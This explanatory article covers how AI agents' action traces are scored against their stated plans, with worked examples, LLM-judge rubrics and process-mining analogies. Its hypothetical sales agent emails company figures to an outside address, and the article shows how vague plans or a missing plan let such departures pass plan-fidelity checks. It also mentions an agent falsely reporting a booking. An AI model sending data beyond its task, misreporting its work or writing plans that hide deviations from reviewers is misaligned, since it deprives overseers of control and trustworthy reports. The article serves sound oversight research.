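# How the level of detail in an AI agent's plan distorts scores of whether it followed the plan

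## Stated plans, action traces and fidelity scores

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to choose actions toward a goal and carry them out through other software, such as a file system, a web browser or an email account. Many agents write out a plan before they start. People who build or supervise agents have begun to score how closely the actions match the plan, but the score depends on the plan's level of detail as well as on what the agent does. Almost any sensible run matches a plan of two broad steps, while a run can fail to match a plan of eight exact steps because of differences that nobody minds. The same run can therefore score well against a broad plan and badly against a detailed one.

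### Agents, tool calls and traces

Anthropic's 2026 post *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent that makes a plan, takes an action, looks at the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. An agent filing the receipts from a business trip might transcribe each photo, pick out the amount and the vendor, choose an expense category and submit the claim. If the company's expense system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy, then use what it learns in the remaining steps. Departures from a plan are therefore normal, and some are improvements.

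An agent acts by making tool calls, each recorded as one action, such as opening a file or sending an email. For each call, the model writes the tool's name and arguments (such as a file path or an email address), and the surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. The action trace is the ordered record of all the tool calls in one run.

Developers often use "trace" more broadly. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses trace, transcript and trajectory as names for the complete record of an attempt, including the model's reasoning and messages, and OpenAI's *Trace grading* uses "trace" similarly. The narrower record is better for comparing a plan with what the agent did, because the agent's own commentary can be wrong. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that reports a successful booking when the airline's database may hold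 no reservation. The outcome is the state of that database at the end of the run, which is distinct from both the agent's report and the calls that led to it.

Even a record of calls doesn't show what the receiving program actually got. It contains the call as the model wrote it and the result that came back. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, examined 47,828 commands that coding agents had issued in real work on Windows machines. Among the commands that carried code, escape sequences or long text, one widely used tool altered 12.0% on the way to the program. When the alteration affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error in 80.7% of cases. Only about a quarter of all the commands had a form open to such changes, so the trace is a fair record of what happened for most calls.

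A stated plan is the set of steps that an agent writes down or receives before it acts. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents whose standing instructions include a plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it, and validate the patch. Other agents draft their own plan for each task. Both kinds of plan are usually advisory, as Liu and colleagues put it, because nothing in the software stops the agent from skipping a step or making a call that the plan does not mention.

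### Why anyone scores the match

Checking whether an agent followed its plan matters in practice because users may approve the plan instead of each action. Anthropic reports that people sometimes stop paying attention to repeated permission prompts, so its coding product offers a mode in which the user reviews, edits and approves the whole plan before the agent acts. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a similar arrangement, in which the agent drafts a plan for approval before it edits any files. This approval is useful only if the plan describes what the agent then does. An auditor reviewing the work afterward would also like to know whether they can read a half-page plan instead of a trace that may run to hundreds of calls.

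Task success does not show whether an agent followed its plan. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* that an agent may reach the right result by an inefficient route, from memory or by luck, whatever plan it announced. It may also follow a plan exactly and fail because the plan was bad.

Anthropic advises evaluators not to require a set sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that a test's designers did not foresee. It recommends grading what the agent produced in most cases. This is a serious objection to scoring the path at all. The advice is good for testing whether an agent can do a job, but it has less force when a person has approved the path. A manager who agreed to an email to the finance team has reason to care whether a copy went elsewhere, however good the summary in it. Still, scoring an agent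 against its own plan can also penalize valid routes, since a sufficiently detailed plan amounts to a required sequence of calls.

### Three scores that count matches

A fidelity score is any number that measures how well an action trace matches a stated plan. The simplest scores start from a list of matches between plan steps and calls. To make the list, an evaluator decides whether each call carries out all or part of each step. The evaluator can then calculate two fractions from the list.

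- Coverage = plan steps that at least one call matches ÷ all plan steps
- Explained share = calls that some plan step accounts for ÷ all calls in the trace

The all-in-order score is stricter. It is 1 if every plan step has a matching call and the matches follow the stated order, and 0 otherwise. Extra calls in between do not affect it.

Suppose a plan has three steps: book a train, book a hotel, and write to the host. The agent books the hotel, books the train, writes to the host and then checks the weather. Every step has a matching call, so coverage is 3/3, or 1. The weather check is an unplanned call because no plan step accounts for it, so the explained share is 3/4. The all-in-order score is 0 because the agent booked the hotel before the train.

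Coverage drops when an agent leaves planned work undone, but extra actions don't affect it. An agent that completes every planned step and then emails a stranger still has a coverage of 1. Only the explained share can drop because of the email, and only if no step in the plan is broad enough to account for it.

All three scores closely resemble metrics in commercial use. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* defines trajectory recall, trajectory precision and an in-order match, which correspond to coverage, explained share and the all-in-order score. (Process mining, the study of event logs from business software, uses "precision" for a different quantity, which is a reason to prefer "explained share".) Google Cloud compares the agent's calls with a reference list of expected calls, including tool names and arguments, so a program can do the matching. A stated plan consists of sentences,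 so matching it to actions requires interpretation. For example, someone or something has to decide whether "find the sales file" accounts for opening one particular spreadsheet. Liu and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by sorting actions into a few broad phases and computing similar fractions over the phases. Oota and colleagues write matching rules for each benchmark and then apply an all-in-order test.

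### A language model as judge

A common solution is to give the plan and the trace to a second language model, called an LLM judge, and ask it for a score. DeepEval's *AI Agent Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation of an evaluation toolkit, describes a plan-adherence metric of this kind. The software extracts the task, the plan and the executed steps from the trace, and a model rates how faithfully the steps follow the plan. According to Anthropic, checks in ordinary code are fast and repeatable but reject valid variations; a model handles open-ended material better, but its scores vary from run to run and need calibrating against human ones.

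The best-documented judge of plan adherence is part of Agent GPA (goal, plan, action), a framework that a group mainly at the data company Snowflake first posted in October 2025. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides evaluation among several judges with one narrow job each, including plan quality, tool selection and execution efficiency. The plan-adherence judge checks whether the trace strictly matches each step of the plan, regardless of the plan's quality.

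The judge first looks for a section of the trace with the label "plan", and failing that infers the plan from the agent's planning notes or to-do list. Its instructions forbid it to fill gaps in the plan from what the agent later did, which would make the comparison circular. If the agent revised its plan on the way, the judge compares each stretch of the run with the plan then in force. It then assigns a whole number from 0 to 3:

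| Score | What the run looks like |
|---|---|
| 3 | The agent completed every step in full. It skipped, reordered or changed nothing without giving a reason, and outside events that it could not foresee account for any deviation. |
| 1 or 2 | The agent carried out most steps as intended. Small deviations or half-finished steps have a plausible explanation. |
| 0 | The agent left out several steps, took them out of order or put other actions in their place, and made no real attempt to explain. |

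The rubric leaves the line between 1 and 2 to the judge's discretion. Its instructions on omissions are firmer. If the plan calls for a tool or a sub-task, leaving it out or incomplete "always counts as a failure of adherence", whatever the effect on the final output. In one worked example, an agent planned to find a climate report with its search tool but instead tried to open a file under a name it had guessed. That omission looks like a real fault, but the rule also penalizes skipping a step that turned out to be unnecessary. The rubric is vaguer about calls that an agent adds after completing its plan. It mentions unexplained new actions only in the description of a 0, alongside omitted and reordered steps.

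Jia and colleagues tested how well the framework agrees with human judgment, using web-research agent traces in which experts had already marked the errors. The most prominent results are for the judges as a set, which caught 267 of the 281 annotated errors (95.0%) in the test half of the data. The better of two single all-purpose judges caught 54.8%. The set's scores matched human scores 73.1% of the time on average, after the researchers merged the two middle grades into one.

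The plan-adherence judge caught 89.2% of the 65 errors that annotators had classed as failures of plan adherence. Only 52.3% of the errors it caught belonged to that class, though Jia and colleagues suspect that incomplete annotation makes the judges look worse on this measure than they are. Its scores matched human scores in 86.4% of traces, again with the middle grades merged, well above the average for the set (which includes an efficiency judge at 35.6%). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after correcting for chance, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's scores also stayed fairly consistent across five runs on the same traces.

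These are good results for an automatic grader, but they don't test how plan detail affects scores. The annotators and the judge graded the same runs against the same plans on the same dimension. If a very detailed plan lowers the judge's score for no good reason, it can also lower the annotators' scores, and the two will still agree.

### Step count and specificity

Plan granularity means how detailed a plan is. Research on agents usually treats it as a single scale from coarse to fine. Adaptive planning methods try to choose a point on that scale for each task. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) argues that most existing methods instead fix the level in advance, and that too coarse a plan makes the agent less effective while too fine a plan makes it less efficient. People who read plans also need the right level of detail. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*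 says that if its agent's to-do list has too little detail, a person can't tell whether the work is on track, and if it has too much, they are overwhelmed with irrelevant information.

For scoring purposes, one scale is not enough. Granularity has two components, and they can move separately:

- Step count is the number of steps into which a plan is divided. "Find the sales file, then compute totals by region" can stand as one step or as two. The words are the same and so are the calls that would carry them out, but the step count has doubled.
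- Specificity is how narrowly a step restricts which calls would carry it out. "Find the sales file" and "open sales_oct.csv" are one step each. Opening a file called sales_oct_v2.csv could satisfy the broader wording and cannot satisfy the narrower one.

Step count and specificity affect scores differently. Step count sets the denominator of coverage, while specificity affects the matches and therefore every score that counts them. The two tend to rise together, since a writer who breaks a task into more steps usually describes each one more exactly. This makes it easy to attribute an effect of one to the other.

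Agent GPA partly accounts for detail in its plan-quality judge, whose criteria favour steps that are detailed enough to be feasible but not wordy. A separate judge scores adherence, without adjusting for how much the plan committed the agent to.

### Nine calls and three plans

In a hypothetical case, a company asks an agent to send October's sales summary to the finance team, and the agent makes nine tool calls.

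| Call | Action |
|---|---|
| c1 | Search files for "October sales" |
| c2 | Open sales_oct.csv |
| c3 | Open sales_oct_v2.csv |
| c4 | Compute totals by region (fails) |
| c5 | Compute totals by region again, with the dates fixed |
| c6 | Write summary.md |
| c7 | Look up the finance team's address |
| c8 | Email the summary to the finance team |
| c9 | Email the summary to an outside address |

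Most of these actions are ordinary office work. The agent finds two versions of a file and opens both, then finds badly formatted dates and repairs them. Only c9 is a real departure from the task, because nobody asked the agent to send sales figures outside the company.

Now suppose that the agent had stated one of three plans before it began.

| Step | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
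| 1 | Prepare the summary | Find the sales file | Search files for "October sales" |
| 2 | Send it out | Compute totals by region | Open sales_oct.csv |
| 3 | | Write the summary | Compute totals by region |
| 4 | | Email it to the finance team | Write summary.md |
| 5 | | | Reopen it to check it |
| 6 | | | Look up the finance lead |
| 7 | | | Look up the finance analyst |
| 8 | | | Email the summary to the finance team |

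The number of steps doubles from Plan A to Plan B and again from Plan B to Plan C. The plans also become more specific, though unevenly. Plan A does not name the recipients. "Compute totals by region" appears word for word in both B and C, while B's "find the sales file" becomes a specific search and file name in C. Plan C also includes a check that the agent never made, and two lookups where the trace has one.

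All three plans are plausible for the same job and are scored against the same trace, so any difference between their scores has to come from the plans and how an evaluator matches them to the calls. A manager who had approved any of them would want to know about c9, but few managers would care that the agent opened a second spreadsheet.

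## How plan steps map to tool calls

Matching the nine calls to a plan is difficult because a step does not always produce exactly one call. Agents retry failed calls, look in two places for one file, combine several steps into a single script, and do some of their work without calling a tool.

### Kinds of correspondence

Six cases cover what an evaluator is likely to meet:

- One-to-one mapping: one call carries out one step. In Plan B, c6 carries out "write the summary", and no other call has anything to do with it.
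- One-to-many mapping: several calls carry out one step. "Find the sales file" takes a search and two file openings (c1, c2 and c3).
- Many-to-one mapping: one call carries out several steps. An agent that can run code could find the file, open it, compute the totals and write the summary in one script, which would account for the first four steps of Plan C.
- Shared call: one call contributes to several steps that also have calls of their own. Opening the spreadsheet (c2) helps to establish that it is the right file, and it also supplies the figures for the totals.
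- Unplanned call: no step accounts for the call. Under Plan B this is c9, the email to an outside address.
- Step with no visible call: the step takes place in the model's reasoning, as with "consider the options".

A step with no visible call lowers the coverage score even when the agent follows it, because the step still counts in the denominator. If Plan B had a fifth step, "consider which totals the readers need", an agent that did everything right would score 4/5. Oota and colleagues avoid this by removing text that describes no action before matching, and by not scoring any remaining step that has no executable action. They also exclude runs in which nothing can be scored or matched, and report them separately. This is fair to the agent, but an agent that planned to weigh the options and never did so also loses no points.

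By contrast, Plan C's "reopen it to check it" requires a tool call, so the absence of one is good evidence that the agent skipped the check. Oota and colleagues also score adherence with a language-model judge, which they instruct to look for evidence in actions or observations and not to accept a mention in the agent's reasoning. Under those instructions, an agent that only wrote "I have checked the summary" would get no credit.

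### The same problem in process mining

Companies faced this problem well before language-model agents existed. Business software keeps an event log, a time-ordered record of what happened in each case, such as a customer's order or a support ticket. Conformance checking, a branch of process mining, compares these logs with a model of how the work is supposed to go. According to *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025), it produces a list of deviations and a measure called trace fitness, which is how closely the record of one case conforms to the model. Trace fitness closely resembles a fidelity score, and *AgentLTL* (2026) applies conformance checking directly to the tool calls of language-model agents.

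The steps of a process model, called activities, are usually broader than the events in the log. *Bridging abstraction layers in process mining* (Baier, Mendling and Weske, 2014) observed that most techniques nevertheless assumed one event per activity. Its main example is a standard process for handling IT incidents, with activities such as "Incident logging", "Initial diagnosis" and "Incident closure". Each event in the log is a change to one field of a ticket. The events "Group" (which team has the ticket) and "Details" both belong to "Incident logging", but neither name resembles it, so comparing names would not reveal the connection.

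The event "CI" is harder to map because it can belong to the initial diagnosis, a later investigation or the closure of the ticket. It records a change to the configuration item, the IT equipment or software that the incident affects. Baier and colleagues use context to decide. A change by first-level support belongs to the initial diagnosis, one by second-level support to the investigation, and one made after somebody has documented the solution to the closure. They map "Group" events by position alone. The first is part of logging the incident, and any later one means that somebody has passed the ticket to another team.

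Baier and colleagues also found many-to-one mappings. A technician who changes the IT infrastructure has to write down both the planned steps and a back-out plan in case something goes wrong. If the software has only one field for both texts, saving them produces one event for two activities. Their method searches the text for words such as "back-out" and, if both activities took place, duplicates the event so that each activity has its own.

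Repeated events are also hard to map to plan steps. When "CI" occurs twice, the log doesn't show whether the staff repeated the whole diagnosis or changed one field twice during a single diagnosis. In the companies' ticketing system, every press of the save button produced events, so two edits by the same person usually meant only that the person saved often, while two edits by different people usually meant repeated work. The sales agent's c4 and c5 are ambiguous in the same way. They look like one step with a retry, but if the plan had said "compute totals" and later "recompute totals after correcting the dates", the same two calls could count as two completed steps.

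Baier and colleagues tested how much these decisions matter, using the incident and planned-change processes from a large German IT outsourcing project. Domain experts first assigned events to activities and specified where one performance of an activity ends and the next begins. The researchers then kept the assignments but replaced the experts' boundaries with simpler rules. Each time, they recalculated conformance with a metric based on the order of activities in the process model.

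| Rule for grouping events | Change process: events grouped correctly | Change process: conformance | Incident process: events grouped correctly | Incident process: conformance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borders from experts | 100% | 83.8% | 100% | 63.8% |
| No borders: one group per activity | 93.4% | 85.4% | 90.7% | 65.5% |
| No other activity's event in between | 51.2% | 77.8% | 73.4% | 62.2% |
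| At most one such event in between | 66.0% | 78.8% | 86.4% | 62.8% |

The behavior is the same in every row, yet conformance varies by almost 8 percentage points in the change process and about 3 in the incident process. In both, the highest score comes from a mapping that the experts considered partly wrong, so a higher score doesn't indicate a better mapping. A badly wrong mapping also doesn't always produce an alarming score. The strictest grouping rule misplaced nearly half of the events in the change process, but conformance fell by only 6 points. The checked sample for that process was small, with 17 cases compared with 401 for incidents. The comparison also leaves out the effect of assigning events to the wrong activity altogether, which could well be larger.

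Sometimes context doesn't settle which activity an event belongs to. Fazzinga, Flesca and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Abstract Argumentation and Machine Learning*, give the example of a hospital record with six events, including a blood sample, a temperature measurement and, last, the insertion of a cannula. The three activities are preparation, hospitalization and pre-surgery. Only pre-surgery can involve a cannula, but the temperature measurement just before it could belong to hospitalization or pre-surgery. Both readings are valid, and coverage is 3/3 on either. Without the cannula, no event is sure evidence of pre-surgery. The blood sample and the temperature measurement can each occur during any of the three activities, so coverage could be 3/3 on one reading and 2/3 on another. Fazzinga and colleagues criticize methods that commit to a single reading of each event, because the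 result then omits the alternatives.

### One-to-one matching with gaps

The simplest way to match a plan with a trace is to pair each step with at most one call and each call with at most one step. Anything without a partner stays unmatched. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *M³-Bench*, use a careful version of this to compare agents' calls with reference calls for tasks that involve images. Their procedure has four stages:

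1. Write each call as a line of text that contains the tool's name and its arguments.
2. Convert each line into a list of numbers with a language model that places similar texts close together, and measure the similarity of every pair.
3. Discard pairs that use different tools or fall below a minimum similarity.
4. Choose the set of pairs with the lowest total cost, where more similar pairs cost less. A standard method called the Hungarian algorithm does this.

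The order of the calls doesn't matter. Dividing the number of pairs by the number of reference calls gives the equivalent of coverage, and dividing it by the number of calls the agent made gives the equivalent of explained share. Zhou and colleagues prefer this method to a language-model judge because anyone can inspect the pairs afterward. They also argue that judges rarely check whether a call's arguments were right.

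One-to-one matching can represent single pairs, unplanned calls and missing steps, but not a step that needs several calls, so a retry always counts as an extra call. The effect is visible in *M³-Bench*, where a judge model removed failed and redundant calls from the reference runs. The agent with the highest average score recovered 62.7% of the reference calls, but only 26.4% of its own calls matched one. Mistakes, retries and sensible exploration all lower the second figure. Zhou and colleagues therefore add separate measures for agents that split one possible round of calls into several, and for agents that merge rounds that should have stayed separate.

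Evaluators also have to decide how closely a call's arguments must match the plan. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating models and agents, can require identical arguments, all the reference arguments with others allowed, or only the same tool name. Text similarity is a more flexible test, but it can miss important differences. Two emails with the same attachment and different recipients are very similar as text, even though the recipient may be the only part that matters.

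### Matching in order

The order of steps matters in many plans. For example, an agent has to write a summary before emailing it. An order-preserving match still pairs steps with calls and allows gaps, but the paired calls must occur in the same order as their steps. This is usually done by finding the longest common subsequence, which is the largest set of pairs that keeps this order. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* reports that the AndroidArena benchmark adopted this method because requiring an exact match of the whole sequence was unfair to agents that needed to explore. *Agent WARPP* (2025) uses it to calculate the share of reference calls that an agent made in the right order, comparing only tool names.

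Dynamic programming avoids trying every combination by solving smaller versions of the problem and building on the results. In the trip from the previous section, the plan was to book a train, book a hotel and write to the host, but the agent booked the hotel first. Each cell below shows the largest number of steps and calls that can be paired in order, using the plan down to that row and the trace up to that column.

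| | Book hotel | Book train | Write to host | Check weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book train | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Book hotel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Write to host | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

*ToolVQA* (2025) gives the rule for filling in the table. If the row's step matches the column's call, the cell's value is the number diagonally up and to the left plus 1. Otherwise, it is the larger of the numbers above and to the left. Cells beyond the edge count as 0. The result, in the bottom right cell, is 2 here, so the agent scores 2/3 when matches must be in order, compared with 3/3 when order is ignored.

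A greedy method would go through the plan in order and match each step to the next available call. This is simpler than dynamic programming but can do much worse. Suppose the plan puts the letter to the host first, but the agent sends it last, after booking the train and the hotel. The greedy method matches the letter to the final call, which leaves no later calls for the two bookings, so the score is 1/3. Dynamic programming leaves the letter unmatched and matches both bookings, so the score is 2/3. Oota and colleagues use dynamic programming instead of greedy matching in their ordered test.

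Order also helps match repeated calls to plan steps. In one sample run, an agent in a simulated house planned to carry a pillow to the sofa and then fetch another. It tried to take the second pillow right after taking the first, and tried again after delivering the first. Only the later attempt can match the step "take the second pillow", because the plan puts that step after the delivery.

The basic version still pairs one step with one call. Dynamic time warping, an older technique, can match one step to several consecutive calls, or several consecutive steps to one call. *Drop-DTW* (2021) extends it to allow unmatched items in either sequence. The paper also explains that removing irrelevant items before aligning the rest is a mistake, because the alignment can't recover an important item that was removed. An evaluator who removes "housekeeping" calls before matching takes the same risk.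 Even Drop-DTW has trouble with an agent that alternates between two steps, because its matches must keep the order of both sequences.

### Labeling every call

An evaluator can also start from the trace and label each call with the step it serves, or "none". This handles one-to-many mappings, since several calls can have the same label, as well as unplanned calls and steps the agent alternates between. Many-to-one mappings and shared calls need an extra rule that allows more than one label per call.

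Liu and colleagues label every action of their coding agents with one of the plan's phases, or "General" if none fits. The label often depends on when the action occurs. For example, writing a new test counts as reproducing the bug if the agent hasn't yet edited the program, and as validating the patch if it has. When an agent runs a script, their software checks whether its code changes files or tests something. Two of the researchers labeled 320 actions by hand, and they agreed almost perfectly with each other and with the software (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.99). This suggests that the labels are reliable for four broad phases. However, the sample consisted of the first action in each phase, so it contained none of the actions that the software had labeled "General". People also agree much less when the steps are narrower.

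Process mining has also used labeling. Tax, Sidorova and colleagues (2016), in *Event Abstraction for Process Mining using Supervised Learning Techniques*, trained a statistical model to label sensor events in a home. Opening the cupboard for dishes and cups could be part of "Eating" or "Taking medicine", and the model used the surrounding events and the time of day to decide. The resulting activity sequences had an average similarity of 0.70 to the true ones, where 1 means identical, and the figure was 0.97 on an artificial photocopier log. Today a language model can do the labeling without training examples. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), a model reads all the recorded conversations, draws up a list of activities and labels each turn from the list. For a fidelity score, the list would have to come from the stated plan, because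 labels drawn from the agent's behavior would fit that behavior whatever the plan was.

Tax and colleagues treat an unbroken run of equal labels as one performance of the activity. This works well for c4 and c5, which become a single computation of totals. But the same rule was the strictest grouping rule that Baier and colleagues tried, and it misplaced nearly half of the events in their change process. An evaluator who measures only coverage can ignore the problem, because coverage doesn't depend on how many times the agent performed a step.

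Labeling requires a decision about every call, including c9. The plan-adherence judge that Jia and colleagues built starts from the planned steps instead. For each step, it records the tool the plan specified, the tool the agent used, where the call occurred, and whether the step was complete, partial or skipped. A step is complete only if the agent used the exact tool in the plan. An audit organized by step has no natural place to record a call that no step led to.

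### Scores for the three plans

For the sales summary, an evaluator can reasonably match several calls to one step in Plans A and B because their steps are broad. Plan C reads more like a list of calls, so a strict evaluator might match each step to one call and require exact arguments, meaning that the call must name any file or person the step names.

| Plan | Matching rule | Coverage | Explained share | All-in-order score | Calls that match no step |
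|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Several calls per step | 2/2 | 9/9 | 1 | None |
| B | Several calls per step | 4/4 | 8/9 | 1 | c9 |
| C | One call per step, exact arguments | 5/8 | 5/9 | 0 | c3, c4, c7, c9 |

Under Plan A, c1 to c6 match "prepare the summary" and the remaining calls match "send it out". The email to an outside address (c9) counts as sending the summary out, so the plan permits it and the score doesn't reflect it. Under Plan B, the three calls that find the file match one step, the two computations match another, and the lookup in c7 is part of emailing the finance team. Plan B names the recipients, so c9 matches no step. It is the only unmatched call, so anyone who reads the list of unmatched calls will see it at once.

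Plan C also leaves c9 unmatched, along with c3, c4 and c7. The call c3 opens a file that the plan doesn't name. Only one computation can match "compute totals by region", and the table pairs that step with c5, which worked, leaving c4 unmatched. The call c7 looks up the team, but the plan names the lead and the analyst. The plan's two lookups and the skipped check are the three steps without a call. A reviewer has to work out which of the four unmatched calls is the leak. The matches also deserve some caution, because a trace of calls doesn't show whether the agent used their results, as *AuditKIT* points out. Here the agent could have opened sales_oct.csv, matching the step, but taken its figures from the file opened in c3.

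Part of the difference between the rows comes from the matching rule. If each step in all three plans can match only one call, coverage stays the same, but the explained share rises with the level of detail, from 2/9 to 4/9 to 5/9. If each step can match several calls, and Plan C still requires exact arguments, the share falls from 9/9 to 8/9 to 6/9. Evaluators who don't state their matching rule could therefore lead readers to opposite conclusions about how detail affects the share.

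The rule for arguments matters just as much. Suppose the agent has one tool for opening files and one for looking up contacts, and the evaluator matches Plan C's steps to calls one-to-one by tool name alone, ignoring order. Coverage rises from 5/8 to 7/8. One newly matched step is "reopen it to check it", which can now pair with the call that opened the second spreadsheet, so the agent gets credit for a check it never made. The email step can pair with either c8 or c9, because both use the same tool.

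### One script, several steps

Suppose a second agent does the same job in three calls. The first call runs a script that searches for "October sales", opens sales_oct.csv, computes the totals by region and writes summary.md. The second looks up the finance team's address, and the third sends one email to the team and nobody else.

If each call may match only one step, Plan C's coverage is 2/8, because the script matches any one of the first four steps and the email matches the last. If a call may match several steps, the script matches all four and coverage rises to 5/8. The lookup matches no step under either rule, because it names the team, so the explained share stays at 2/3. Under the stricter rule, this agent scores well below the one that sent sales figures outside the company, which had 5/8. Plan A's coverage is 2/2 under both rules, since the script is one way of preparing the summary.

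Scripts like this are common. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Programmatic tool calling* describes an agent that checks whether 20 employees have stayed within their budgets. The agent writes one script that makes all 20 lookups and returns only the names of those who overspent, so the model doesn't have to read each result.

In Anthropic's system, each tool call made by the script also produces its own entry, with a "caller" field that identifies the script. If the sales agent's script used tools for all four operations, the evaluator could match those inner calls one-to-one and get 5/8 without changing the rule. The explained share would be 5/6 if the script itself didn't count as a call and 5/7 if it did. A script that does the work in plain Python leaves no inner entries, so the evaluator has to read the code, as Liu and colleagues' software does, or accept that one call can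 match several steps.

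## Why a vague plan scores too high

The sales agent gets full marks against Plan A even though it emailed an outside address (c9), and any vague plan can hide a departure in the same way. If the agent's calls stay the same, rewriting its plan in vaguer terms will usually raise the fidelity score or leave it unchanged.

### The traces a plan permits

*Evaluating Conformance Measures in Process Mining using Conformance Propositions* (Syring, Tax and van der Aalst, 2019) defines a process model's behavior as the set of traces the model allows, regardless of the notation it is written in. The same definition applies to a stated plan, whose permitted traces are all the action traces that would count as following it. For now, a trace counts if every step in the plan has a matching call, the matches come in the stated order, and every call belongs to some step.

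Plan A permits the sales agent's nine calls. Plan B would permit the first eight but not the ninth. Both permit a huge number of other traces, because neither limits how many files the agent may open. But Plan A also permits traces in which the agent sends the summary to a journalist or posts it on the company's website.

The argument that vagueness can only help a score has four steps:

1. A trace follows a plan if it is one of the plan's permitted traces.
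2. A vaguer step accepts every call that the narrower step accepted, and perhaps others. Putting it in place of the narrower step can add permitted traces but can't remove any.
3. A trace that followed the narrower plan therefore also follows the vaguer one.
4. If following the plan scores 1 and not following it scores 0, the score of a fixed trace can rise when the plan becomes vaguer, but it can't fall.

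Syring and colleagues include the corresponding rule for process models among 21 propositions about conformance measures. The rule is that recall (the share of the recorded behavior that a model allows) must never fall when the model is changed to allow more behavior. They mark it as broadly supported in the field.

Making one step vaguer, without changing the number of steps, can't lower coverage or explained share if the evaluator always picks the best set of matches. Every match that was possible before is still possible, and there may be new ones. For example, step 6 of Plan C, "look up the finance lead", matches nothing in the trace. If it read "look up a finance contact", it would match the lookup of the team's address (c7). Under the strict one-call-per-step rule, coverage would then rise from 5/8 to 6/8 and explained share from 5/9 to 6/9. Loosening step 2 from "open sales_oct.csv"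 to "open a sales file" would change neither score, because that step already has its one call.

### Where the argument fails

This argument applies only to vague wording, and a plan with fewer steps can score lower. Suppose the agent had stopped after writing the summary and emailed nobody. It would have completed three of Plan B's four steps (coverage 3/4) but only one of the two steps in Plan A, the coarser plan (coverage 1/2).

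Under a rule proposed by Syring and colleagues, a model can't have lower recall than another if it allows every trace the other allows. They prove that two models allowing exactly the same traces must therefore have the same recall. Coverage doesn't meet this condition, because it divides by the number of steps in the plan. Splitting "find the sales file, then compute totals by region" into two steps changes that number without changing which traces the plan permits.

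Premise 2 also fails for some rewordings that look like simple loosening. "Find the sales file" seems broader than "open sales_oct.csv", but it describes a result, while "open sales_oct.csv" describes an action. If sales_oct.csv is an outdated copy, an agent that opens only that file has carried out the narrower step but not the broader one. This problem doesn't arise when "email the summary to the finance team" becomes "send it out", because anyone who has emailed the summary to the team has sent it out.

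The argument also holds only if the evaluator matches steps to calls correctly, and some established measures give scores that correct matching would not. Of the seven recall measures that Syring and colleagues examined, three can give a lower score to a model that allows more. One of these, causal footprint recall, compares a table for the log with a table for the model, each showing which activities can directly follow which, and counts the entries that differ. In their example, adding one optional activity to a model raised the mismatches from 6 of 36 entries to 14 of 49, so recall fell from 0.83 to 0.71. The larger model still allowed everything the smaller one did. Its score fell because the added activity never occurred in the log, which has no bearing on whether the log fits the model.

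A judge who distrusts vague wording can break the rule in much the same way. The judge looks for a call that prepares the summary, finds a search, some file openings and a calculation, and decides that the agent never clearly did what it had announced. DeepEval's documentation page *Plan Adherence* describes a mode of the metric that could encourage this judgment. The mode uses Jev, a judging model that DeepEval distinguishes from a language model. One of Jev's three questions is whether the agent carried out every planned step "explicitly and in the stated order". A step that is "only implied" counts as a failure, and the question counts for half the score. Jev could plausibly answer yes for Plan B and no for Plan A on the same trace, which would give the vaguer plan the lower score on that question. Such a judge's score depends on how clearly the agent wrote the plan as well as on whether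 the agent followed it.

### The flower model

The flower model is a standard example in process mining of a model that is as vague as possible. It permits its activities in any order and any number of times. It is named for its diagram, where the activities surround a single point like petals.

*Measuring Precision of Modeled Behavior*, by Adriansyah, Munoz-Gama and colleagues, illustrates this problem with a hospital's records of cancer treatment. The log covers 5,000 cases, but the patients took only four routes through nine activities, such as examination, allergy test, chemotherapy and operation. A precise model that permits only those four routes fits every case. A flower model, which permits the same nine activities in any order and any number of times, also fits every case, and it would still fit if the hospital operated on patients without examining them. It permits 6,561 sequences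 of four activities, only three of which occur in the log.

Adriansyah and colleagues warn that the flower model "may provide misleading insights" despite its perfect fit. Process mining therefore measures precision as well as fit. Precision is lower when a model permits much more than the log contains. Fidelity scores for agents usually aren't paired with a similar measure.

The closest equivalent in an agent's plan is a single step, "do the task". Any call that plausibly serves the task matches this step, so coverage is 1/1 and the explained share is close to 1 for almost any competent run. The plan differs from a flower model in that a judge who knows the task can still reject unrelated calls. DeepEval's metric gives its judge both the task and the plan. In the sales example, the task names the finance team, so that judge might well mark down the email to an outsider even under "do the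 task". But it would be comparing the trace with the user's request, and would mark the email down even if the agent had written no plan.

### Agents that state no plan

DeepEval's metric, in its default mode, gives an agent a passing score of 1 when it finds no plan to check. A language model searches the trace for a plan, including any plan implied by the agent's reasoning. The documentation still described this default in November 2026.

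The default score of 1 for an agent that states no plan applies in at least two of the three modes. When Jev does all the judging, each of its three questions includes the option "The agent states no plan", and choosing it gives the agent a score of 1. In the hybrid mode, a language model extracts the plan and Jev rates how well the agent followed it. The description of that mode doesn't mention the default, but the list of common questions on the same page includes it without limiting it to any mode. According to that list, an unexpected perfect score usually means the trace isn't recording the agent's reasoning.

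Nous, a small evaluation package for the Rust programming language, has the same default. Its instructions tell the judge to score 1.0 if the agent stated no explicit plan, as "benefit of the doubt". The package returns no score when the agent's messages are missing from the record, but it doesn't do the same when the plan is missing.

The default score of 1 has a logical basis, since an agent with no plan has broken no plan, and "the agent carried out every step" is trivially true when there are no steps. Counting gives a less clear answer. Coverage is 0/0, which is undefined, and the explained share of the sales agent's trace would be 0/9, since there are no steps to account for any of it. Giving a score of 1 treats the missing plan as a flower model, which allows any behavior.

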